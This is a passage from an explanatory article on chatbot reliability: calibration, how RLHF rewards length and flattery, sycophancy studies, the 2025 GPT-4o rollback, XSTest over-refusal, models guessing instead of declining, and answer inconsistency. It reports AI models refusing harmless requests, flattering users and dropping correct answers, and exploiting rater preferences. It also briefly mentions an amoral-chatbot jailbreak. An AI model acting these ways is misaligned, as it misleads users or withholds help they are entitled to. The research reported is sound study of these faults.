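| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 Chat (70B) | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

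On trivia, stated confidence was better calibrated for every model, and the calibration error for ChatGPT and GPT-4 fell by half or more. The models had therefore kept some usable information about their own accuracy that their ordinary answers did not show. The method worked much less well on misconceptions, where a warning would have been most useful. Asking the model for several answers helped there, as considering alternatives helps overconfident people, but asking it to reason step by step first did not help.

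The sampling comparison is rough, because ten attempts can give only ten levels of confidence. Tian and colleagues used it because companies often did not release their models' probabilities. They could read the probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model directly, and found that RLHF generally made its calibration worse. Later models are still overconfident, as the title of *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) indicates.

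### How raters' tastes enter the reward

A labeller comparing two responses may not have the time or knowledge to check every claim, but can see at once which is better written. Mitchell observes in a doctoral dissertation that labellers often prefer the more eloquent response to the more factual one, which leads to models "optimized for rhetoric rather than truth". Schulman said in his lecture that RLHF relied on what people found convincing.

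Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes the method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. Even before the reward model is involved, a labeller's choice only approximates what is useful to the person asking.

Reinforcement learning can turn labellers' slight preference into a habit in the model, as it did with ChatGPT's jokes. Suppose labellers choose the more confident of two otherwise equal responses 55% of the time. Under the reward model's formula, confidence then adds about 0.2 to a response's reward, even when the response is wrong.

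### Longer answers

OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on trainers, who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive, and partly on training too hard against the reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect using Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They started with models trained on demonstrations and applied RLHF with three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions, votes on technical questions, and artificially generated preferences between assistant replies.

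To separate length from other qualities, they compared the rewards of responses of similar length before and after RLHF. They also repeated the training with a reward that depended only on how close a response was to a target length. The last two rows show how often each model's responses beat those of the demonstration-trained model, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Assistant replies |
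|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with normal RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On general questions, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. A reward based only on length did about as well as the normal one on all three tasks, which is a poor result for reward models meant to learn what people value.

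The judges in these comparisons were OpenAI models simulating human raters, and they may favour long responses. Such a bias cannot fully explain the results, though. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight responses to each general question, the win rate was only 48%, even though these responses were longer than those of the model trained on length alone. Training for length seems to have made answers more descriptive as well as longer.

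The reward models' scores tracked length more reliably than quality, though a longer answer can also be a better one. The reward model for general questions predicted the human choice only 61.5% of the time, and its scores correlated strongly with length (0.72). The researchers tried penalising length, strengthening the KL penalty and balancing the training data, but none of these changes worked on all three tasks.

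### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is another way to please a rater without being right. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's models with questions from made-up users who first described their background and views. On questions about philosophy and about AI language research, the largest models, with 52 billion parameters, chose the answer that matched the user's view more than 90% of the time. Smaller models did this less often.

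Those questions were matters of opinion. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) also tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on questions with correct answers. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Asking a chatbot to check itself was therefore a poor test, because it might abandon a correct answer as readily as a wrong one.

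Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in about 15,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had released. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people chose, although on its own it raised a response's chances by only about 6 percentage points. They also tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a flattering response that endorsed the misconception above a short, truthful correction 95% of the time. When the truthful response also explained the error helpfully, it usually scored higher, but for the most difficult misconceptions the flattering response still scored higher 45% of the time. Raters and reward models favored truthful responses, but less reliably when the truth was unwelcome or hard to check.

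### Style taken for substance

In 2023 many developers trained small open models on ChatGPT's responses, hoping to reproduce its abilities cheaply. Schulman predicted that these models would make things up more often. The argument about Han Solo applies to them, because a small model copying ChatGPT's answers learns to answer questions whose answers it has never stored. Goldberg added that it may also copy ChatGPT's "I don't know" when the small model does have the answer.

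In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of data. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, more imitation data improved scores little or not at all, and sometimes lowered them. Starting from a larger base model did improve scores.

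The models trained to imitate ChatGPT had picked up its confident tone and tidy structure but not its knowledge, and crowdworkers often failed to notice. OpenAI's labellers were screened and trained more than typical crowdworkers, so they may have been harder to fool, but they had the same difficulty judging answers to questions outside their own knowledge.

### Refusing harmless requests

Training against harm could also make a chatbot refuse safe requests along with harmful ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured this problem with *XSTest*, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One safe prompt is a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

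With Meta's default instructions, the largest Llama 2 Chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused about another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused about 6%. The researchers suggested that Llama 2 Chat reacted too strongly to particular words, such as "kill", regardless of what the request meant. Removing Meta's default instructions reduced these refusals but did not eliminate them, so the training was partly responsible.

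The prompts are deliberately misleading, so these rates overstate how often the models refused ordinary users. But the gap between the models is informative, because GPT-4 also refused nearly all the unsafe prompts. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most when a model responds to a request's wording. A model that better identifies what the user wants can be both more helpful and less harmful.

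### Which faults did the base models already have?

Some of these faults existed before feedback training. Base models already produced falsehoods, including superstitions that GPT-3 repeated on TruthfulQA, and human feedback reduced some of those errors.

Sycophancy was also present before feedback training. Perez and colleagues found about as much of it in models with no reinforcement learning as in models with a great deal. A base model may learn it from ordinary text, where people who state an opinion often get replies from others who share it. Feedback training did not remove it, and Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against Claude 2's reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

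The evidence that feedback training caused the other faults is stronger. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated until that training. Singhal and colleagues found that responses grew longer during reinforcement learning, after the models had already learned from demonstrations how to answer. A base model has no policy about harmful requests, so a habit of refusing harmless ones must come from later training or the developer's instructions.

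### Flattery and warmth in 2025 and 2026

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later began to withdraw it because the model had become far too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its tests looked good and a trial group of users seemed to like the update. OpenAI did not specifically test for sycophancy before releases.

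A friendly style can cause errors even without a reward. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, on the rewritten responses, then asked the models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

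Training for warmth raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points; the original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points. When the user stated a false belief, such as thinking that London was the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points.

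Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so they had not lost ability in general. Their responses were shorter, but length accounted for little of the difference in errors. In the most telling check, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

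## Did they admit what they did not know, and could users spot the errors?

A chatbot's ignorance does little harm if the chatbot admits it or the user notices the wrong answer. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested both safeguards in models released between 2020 and 2023. The newer models gave more correct answers than the older ones, but they also gave more wrong answers because they left far fewer questions unanswered.

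### Sorting 4.2 million responses

The researchers tested 32 models from three families. Ten were OpenAI's GPT models, from the smallest GPT-3 to two versions of GPT-4. Ten were Meta's LLaMA models, and twelve were BLOOM models from BigScience, the collaboration that released T0. The researchers chose five kinds of task whose difficulty they could grade. The table's last column gives the percentage of people the researchers expected to fail each example.

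| Task | Example | Questions | What makes it harder | Expected to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24427 + 7120 | 3,142 | More carrying | 35% |
| Anagrams | Unscramble "ngiotuq" (quoting) | 1,570 | More letters | 50% |
| Geography | Name the largest city within 27 km of Toronto | 2,341 | A less well-known city | 92% |
| Science | Choose what happens when light shines through a diamond | 1,544 | People's ratings of difficulty | 37% |
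| Changing a text | Extract the domain from an email address | 730 | Longer texts, more changes | 39% |

The researchers asked the models each question in 15 wordings, which were taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams and web pages. This produced about 4.2 million responses, so they wrote software to mark them.

The difficulty scores come from a survey in which people estimated how likely others were to fail. Most respondents were not experts, so the scores for some tasks are usually high, as the Toronto example shows. Most people may therefore fail a question that is among the easiest of its kind.

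The software classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. A response counted as avoidant if it did not attempt an answer. The model might admit that it did not know, refuse on ethical grounds, or produce irrelevant text. GPT-3, for example, responded to a request about the moon landing with a list of more requests.

If $c$, $a$ and $i$ are the numbers of correct, avoidant and incorrect responses, two of the study's measures are

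$$\text{prudence}=\frac{c+a}{c+a+i}\qquad\qquad\text{guessing rate}=\frac{i}{a+i}$$

Prudence is the share of responses that are not wrong. The guessing rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of none, when it failed to answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues call this "ultracrepidarianism", from an old word for giving opinions on things beyond one's knowledge.

Suppose two models each respond to 100 questions:

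| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 60 |
| Avoidant | 50 | 5 |
| Incorrect | 20 | 35 |
| Prudence | 80% | 65% |
| Guessing rate | 20 of 70 (29%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Correct when it attempts an answer | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60 of 95 (63%) |

Model B is twice as accurate, but when it fails, it nearly always gives a wrong answer rather than declining to answer. The last row, which is not one of the study's measures, shows that someone who has just received an answer has slightly more reason to believe it if it came from B than from A, despite B's much higher guessing rate.

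The guessing rate can also rise without any new errors. If model A correctly answered 40 of the 50 questions it had avoided, it would still have 20 wrong answers, but they would now be 20 of 30 failures, and its guessing rate would rise from 29% to 67%. The rate is informative only alongside the number of errors, which Zhou and colleagues also reported.

Another measure, difficulty concordance, is how well the difficulty of questions separates a model's successes from its failures. It is highest for a model that correctly answers every question up to a certain difficulty and none above it. The higher it is, the more easily a user can predict which questions the model will answer correctly.

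### More answers, right and wrong

Models with instruction tuning or human feedback were correct more often than base models and avoided fewer questions. In the GPT family, avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, and wrong answers increasingly replaced it. Avoidance rose a little with GPT-3.5-turbo, then almost disappeared with GPT-4. The LLaMA family changed in the same direction, but less. "They are answering almost everything these days," said José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, as quoted in Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*.

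All the models did worse on questions that people found harder, so a user's sense of difficulty was a useful guide. But most models still made mistakes on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of these right, after adjusting for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice questions. The one exception was GPT-4 in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Elsewhere, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

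The models did not avoid harder questions more often either, although people usually start to decline some questions as they get harder. The researchers found only a few weak correlations between difficulty and avoidance, for example in the last three GPT models on anagrams, geography and science. In some other cases, avoidance rose at first and then levelled off while errors kept increasing. Users therefore could not assume that a model had some basis for its answer to a very hard question just because it gave one.

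### Separating tuning from size

GPT-4 and GPT-3 differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot show whether size or later training reduced avoidance. Zhou and colleagues therefore used pairs of models that shared a base. BigScience had released BLOOM in six sizes, from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, each with an instruction-tuned version called BLOOMz. Meta had released Llama 2 in three sizes, each with a tuned version called Llama 2 Chat.

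The two models in each pair are the same size and learned from the same original text, so any difference between them comes from the later training. Comparing base models of different sizes shows the effect of scale, because none of them has had that later training. The researchers plotted the results against the computation used in training, with separate trends for base and tuned models.

Instruction tuning and scale both replaced some avoidance with wrong answers. Tuned models avoided far fewer questions than base models and gave many more wrong answers. Even without tuning, larger models gave more correct answers but also considerably more incorrect ones.

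The pairs are weaker evidence about human feedback in particular. Six of the nine are BLOOM models, which BigScience tuned on research datasets without human rankings, so RLHF cannot explain their lower avoidance. Learning that a question calls for an answer may be enough to reduce avoidance, which fits Schulman's argument that demonstrations can teach a model to guess. Only the three Llama 2 pairs include RLHF, and Meta combined it with other training.

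### Stack Overflow's flood of plausible answers

On 5 December 2022, days after ChatGPT's launch, moderators at the programming site Stack Overflow banned answers generated with it. They said that the answers were often incorrect but "typically look like" good ones, and that people without the expertise to check them had posted thousands. Finding the errors often took a careful reading by someone who knew the subject well.

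Writing a good answer on the site normally takes longer than reading one, which limits how much bad material the volunteers have to remove. ChatGPT reversed this. In the discussion below the announcement, one user pointed out that ChatGPT could produce an answer in seconds that took minutes to check. Another reported that some members who had written only a few answers in years were posting more than 50 in a day. Poor human answers had been easier to recognise because they were usually badly written or lacked an explanation.

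The moderators acted against users as well as individual posts, and the ban applied even to answers that would otherwise have been acceptable. The site also increased the time new members had to wait between answers from three minutes to 30.

The ban was temporary at first because only the moderators present that weekend had agreed to it. Its original wording, as given in Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*, mentions only ChatGPT. The moderators later extended the ban to all generative AI, including using it to reword a person's own answer, and it was still in force in July 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026). The stated reason is still that too few AI answers are correct, but that judgement dates from 2022, so the policy is poor evidence about current models.

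### Programmers as judges

The moderators did not publish an error rate. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) measured one in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* by giving 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5. They compared its answers with the human answers the askers had accepted, and with documentation and tutorials.

They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers, counting an answer as incorrect if it contained even one false statement. ChatGPT made errors in 45% of its answers to the site's most viewed questions and 58% of its answers to the least viewed. It also did better on questions from before its launch than on later ones. Both patterns suggest that it was more accurate on subjects that its training data covered well, as with court cases and mental disorders.

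Most of the mistakes were not obvious to a reader. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which programming software flags immediately. Far more were in the logic or in the use of functions, some of which did not exist. One type of faulty loop could never run because it required a number to be both below 0 and above 10.

The researchers then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to judge answers to up to eight of the questions. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and the human one in the same format, without labels. They had 20 minutes in total and got through about five questions on average. They could search the web and run code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

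The programmers missed the errors in ChatGPT's incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven said its clear, thorough and logical-sounding explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their lack of expertise, although there was no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors. With so few participants, the study could easily have failed to detect one.

Overall, the programmers judged the answers well. They rated the human answers 4.4 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.2, and they preferred the human answers 65% of the time. They also recognised ChatGPT's answer in 81% of cases by its formal style and tidy structure, though some of them found the same qualities persuasive.

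Programmers in the study sometimes chose a faulty answer over a better one. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was incorrect 77% of the time. This does not show that errors made an answer more attractive, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. If the programmers had ignored accuracy altogether, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would still have been incorrect. They preferred ChatGPT only about 20 times, so the gap between 63% and 77% could be due to chance.

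### Checking answers outside programming

Zhou and colleagues ran a larger survey of how well people could check a model's output. They recruited participants online, showed them questions with models' responses, and asked whether each response was correct, incorrect or avoidant. Participants could also choose "unsure". The most serious mistake was accepting an incorrect answer as correct.

This mistake was rare enough to be safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Anyone can compare the letters of "quoting" with those of "ngiotuq" without solving the anagram first. But someone who does not know which city near Toronto is the largest cannot check the model's answer just by reading it.

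According to Futurism, participants misjudged the accuracy of answers between 10% and 40% of the time. They recognised that some questions were hard, but were not correspondingly more suspicious of the answers. Letting them choose "unsure" did not solve the problem. In the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, the researchers attributed this to overconfidence.

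The two studies complement each other because Kabir and colleagues tested a few people who had relevant skills and could run the code, while most participants in the other survey were not experts. In both, participants knew their task was to look for errors. Someone who asks a chatbot a question in the middle of other work may check the answer less carefully, so the rate of missed errors could be higher in ordinary use.

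People notice when a model avoids a question much more easily than when it gives a wrong answer. If users accept 30% of wrong answers, they would accept 6 of model A's 20 and 10 or 11 of model B's 35. Model B's users would also get twice as many correct answers, so B is clearly better for a crossword clue, but perhaps not for a drug dose.

### Were the newer models less reliable?

The claim in the study's title depends on "reliable" meaning that users can predict when a model will fail. Early models were reliable in this sense, though useless for arithmetic. They failed at simple sums such as 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, which encouraged people to trust them with arithmetic, but they still got some sums wrong, and users could no longer easily predict which ones.

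Much of the older models' avoidance of questions consisted of irrelevant text, which showed users that the model had failed but was not a deliberate warning. Base models had rarely admitted ignorance, so tuning did not take away an existing habit. Zhou and colleagues found that tuned models shifted from irrelevant text towards admitting that they did not know, and described this as a positive trend. The shift was inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

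Base models sometimes produced irrelevant text in response to easy questions that they could have answered if the prompt had been carefully worded. The study used natural instructions and questions, the kind of prompt that base models handle worst. With few-shot prompts, GPT-3 would probably have avoided fewer questions and differed less from its successors.

As avoidance fell, the tuned models gave markedly more wrong answers, and people often missed these new errors. There was no range of difficulty in which users could fully trust the newer models. The evidence does not show that they were worse overall, because they were also correct more often and less sensitive to wording.

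Researchers who commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) praised the study but questioned how far it applied. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia noted that anagrams, long sums and geographical puzzles are unusually hard for language models, and doubted that many people used chatbots for them. Anagrams are especially hard because the models process tokens rather than single letters. The science questions and the text tasks, which included schedules and lists of medicines, were closer to everyday requests.

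Others objected to the age of the models. *Nature* received the paper in June 2023 and published it in September 2024, two weeks after OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Pablo Haya of the Autonomous University of Madrid thought the findings probably still applied to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which used much the same approach as the models in the study. He expected o1 to be different. When he tried some of the paper's examples on an early version of o1, it did much better on problems GPT-4 had failed.

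Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that their study left out models with long reasoning or outside tools. In a separate document, they published examples of failures by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. O1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some very hard questions, the o1 models spent more than 100 seconds reasoning and then gave a wrong answer instead of responding that they could not solve the problem.

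These examples show that the newer models still had the same kinds of fault, but not how often the faults occurred. The researchers described the examples as anecdotal, and took the questions meant to test avoidance from the hardest 1%. Haya's trial was just as informal. The researchers and Haya could both be right, since a model may solve far more of the problems and still guess at the rest.

### Guessing in late 2026

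Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now publishes almost the same ratio as Zhou and colleagues. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The company divides the number of incorrect answers by the number of all responses that were not correct, and calls the result the hallucination rate. The only difference from the guessing rate is that partly correct answers count in that total but not as errors.

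Leading models now differ widely in how often they guess when they lack a correct answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, while *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The rates have also changed quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer its difficult questions wrongly than correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra guessed much less and was no less accurate.

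Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy, so the September and November figures may not be comparable. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse.

A model that makes few errors can also have a high guessing rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the test, with 79% of its answers correct. Its net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises incorrect ones, is 67 on a scale from −100 to 100. If that score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, about 12% of its answers were wrong. Those wrong answers are part of the 21% it did not get right, so its guessing rate would be 12 out of 21, or about 57%.

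Making models larger or training them to be helpful therefore did not make the fault inevitable. Google's and OpenAI's latest models are far more capable than any in the 2024 study, yet one of them rarely guesses. Zhou and colleagues had already suggested that avoidance might have fallen because developers wanted high benchmark scores and assistants that looked diligent, both of which favour attempting an answer. They proposed training models on data about which questions people find hard and which errors people overlook, to teach them when to decline. Hernández-Orallo also suggested that chatbots should say they do not know when a question exceeds a set level of difficulty.

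The 2026 rates do not show which training changes made the difference. They come from questions about facts, so they also do not measure whether models still fail at easy anagrams or whether people have become better at noticing wrong answers.

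## Did the same question get the same answer?

A user who doubts an answer can ask the question again, but an early chatbot might give a different answer the second time. Answers changed for three main reasons:

- Software chose each token partly at random, so a model could respond differently to an identical prompt. In early 2023, ChatGPT sometimes accepted a sentence as correct English and then rejected the same sentence.
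- Small changes in wording could matter. Given a sentence about kids playing in water in the street, ChatGPT correctly said that "Kids are running from zombies" did not follow from it. It then said that "Children are fleeing from zombies" did.
- Companies updated their models. In March 2023 GPT-4 correctly said that 17,077 is a prime number. In June it said the opposite.

### Temperature

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. If a model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, the software picks that token with probability

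$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest token, and at 0 the software always picks it. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 60% probability and "no" 40%:

| Temperature | Chance of "yes" | Chance that two answers differ |
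|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 3% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature makes the answer repeatable without making it more likely to be right. If a model's probability for "yes" is only slightly higher than for "no", it will always answer "yes" at temperature 0. Developers could set the temperature through OpenAI's API, but people using the ChatGPT website could not.

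### The same sentence, ten times

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, gave three OpenAI models 80 sentences, half of them grammatically correct, and asked whether each one was correct. They asked about each sentence ten times, using the default settings.

| Model | Tested | Correct answers | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
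| text-davinci-002 | November 2022 | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | January 2023 | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| ChatGPT | February 2023 | 57.0% | 75.0% |

All three models scored only slightly above the 50% that a model would get by always answering "yes". On average, 1.84 of the ten answers about a sentence contradicted the model's more common answer, out of a possible five. Text-davinci-003 was the most consistent, probably because it answered "yes" to almost everything.

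Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer would not have solved the problem. When the researchers did this, the models did even worse on ungrammatical sentences. The share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, because random variation had been hiding some of the models' bias toward "yes".

Dentella and colleagues also tested 80 native English speakers. They found no significant difference between people and models on the grammatical sentences, but people did far better on the ungrammatical ones. People's answers also became more consistent with repetition, while the models' answers did not.

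The cause of the bias towards "yes" is uncertain. Dentella and colleagues suggested that the models might say "yes" when unsure, or that they had seen far more correct English than incorrect English in training. Training with human feedback does not seem to explain the bias by itself. Although text-davinci-003 had this training and text-davinci-002 did not, ChatGPT also had it and said "yes" less often than text-davinci-003.

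A model can write correct English and still have low accuracy when judging whether the test sentences are grammatical. Some of them had several clauses nested inside one another, and one was ungrammatical only because it lacked the verb "won".

### The same question in other words

In *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023) measured prompt sensitivity, or how much an answer changes when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. They tested the May 2023 version of ChatGPT and the July 2023 version of GPT-4. In one task, the models judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. The researchers then paraphrased the second sentence or swapped the order of the two, neither of which should change the answer. In another test, they negated the second sentence, which should change a "yes" to a "no".

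The table shows how often each model gave inconsistent answers, in percent. Electra-large is an older and much smaller model that researchers trained for this task.

| Change | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Electra-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase from an existing dataset | 9.4 | 16.3 | 5.5 |
| Paraphrase by the model itself | 14.4 | 13.4 | – |
| Order of sentences swapped | 13.0 | 11.0 | 5.3 |
| Second sentence negated | 26.0 | 33.5 | 77.0 |

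The chatbots handled negation much better than the older model. Their rates fell to about 7% when Jang and Lukasiewicz counted only pairs that the chatbot had judged correctly before the change. But ChatGPT was more easily affected by word choice and order than Electra-large. It gave defensible but contradictory answers about one pair of sentences. It first said that a sentence about six pepperoni pizzas and two six-packs of soft drinks meant the same as one about six pizzas and soda. With the sentences swapped, it said that they differed because the type of pizza and the drinks were not the same.

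Some of the paraphrases changed the meaning slightly, so the rates somewhat overstate the problem. In a related task, one paraphrase replaced "a boy" with "a young man", and ChatGPT reasonably declined to treat them as equivalent. Random sampling may also explain some of the changed answers, but other evidence shows that wording has its own effect. *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (2023) tested Bard and ChatGPT on common misconceptions about computer security. Paraphrasing the questions led to inconsistent answers on about 45% of the misconceptions, more than repeating the same question did.

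Lowering the temperature does not remove this effect. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) scored how much a model's answers to paraphrased questions differed. Even at temperature 0, and with a prompt meant to make the model more consistent, the score was above 0.2 in 14.4% of tests for GPT-4 and 37.5% for GPT-3.5.

Jang and Lukasiewicz tried other remedies with little success. Two different prompt designs gave similar results. Adding two worked examples, which often improves accuracy, made ChatGPT less consistent in most tests. On the sentence pairs, it changed 31% of its answers after a swap, up from 13% without the examples. In several cases, ChatGPT changed its answer when the researchers reversed the order of the examples. GPT-4 showed no clear improvement over ChatGPT in 77% of the comparisons. Zhou and colleagues did find, however, that instruction-tuned models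 were less sensitive to wording than base models.

### GPT-4 in March and June

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each version received the same prompts through the API, at a temperature of 0.1. The figures below are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
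|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers, correct | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Code that passed tests as written | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Code that passed after removing extra text | 52.0 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

**Primes.** In the first test, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half were prime and half were not. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, which raised GPT-4's accuracy in March from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June GPT-4 did not follow the instruction, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. It answered that about 99% of the numbers were not prime, so it was right about half the time.

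GPT-3.5 improved for a related reason. Its March version tended to write "No" and then give reasoning that led to the opposite conclusion, and the researchers scored the first answer. The June version gave its reasoning before its answer.

**Sensitive questions.** Chen and colleagues wrote 100 questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 refused more of them in June than in March, but explained its refusals less often. It also became harder to trick. A popular prompt that told the model to play an amoral chatbot got direct answers to 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June.

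The prompt asked for code only, but in June GPT-4 added formatting marks around it. These marks make code easier to read in a chat window, but they stopped it from running when the researchers sent the whole response to an automatic judge. With the marks removed, GPT-4's June code was correct more often than its March code.

To find out how much of the change was random, Chen and colleagues ran an opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than sampling alone would explain. Individual answers can also change when the average score barely moves. GPT-4's accuracy on medical exam questions fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

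### Had GPT-4 lost an ability?

In the first version of the paper, from July 2023, the mathematics test used only prime numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on these fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and news headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) argued that these results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. The argument had three main parts:

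1. A model acquires its capabilities in its long initial training, which companies do not repeat. Later training mainly changes how the model behaves, including which abilities it displays.
2. If every number in a test is prime, a model that always says "prime" gets a perfect score. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always said "prime" in March and "composite" in June. GPT-3.5 had changed in the other direction.
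3. The March version only seemed to be checking for divisors. For 19,997, it listed the primes it needed to try and then stated that none of them divided the number, without showing any division.

They concluded that all four versions were about equally bad at recognising primes and were guessing in different ways.

Chen and colleagues then added the 500 composite numbers. Calling every number prime would now have scored 50%, so it could no longer explain GPT-4's March score of 84.0%. But Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composite numbers with a factor below 30, so that a model could not identify them by their last digit. Chen and colleagues had instead drawn theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 67% of composite numbers end in 5 or an even digit. A model that called these composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%.

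Several of GPT-4's published answers to the prime test are compatible with a simple shortcut like this, though the match does not prove that the model used one. In March, GPT-4 correctly ruled out 16,450 as a prime because the number is even and 9,175 because it is divisible by 5, but it wrongly stated that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. Chen and colleagues checked eight of the March responses by hand and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct.

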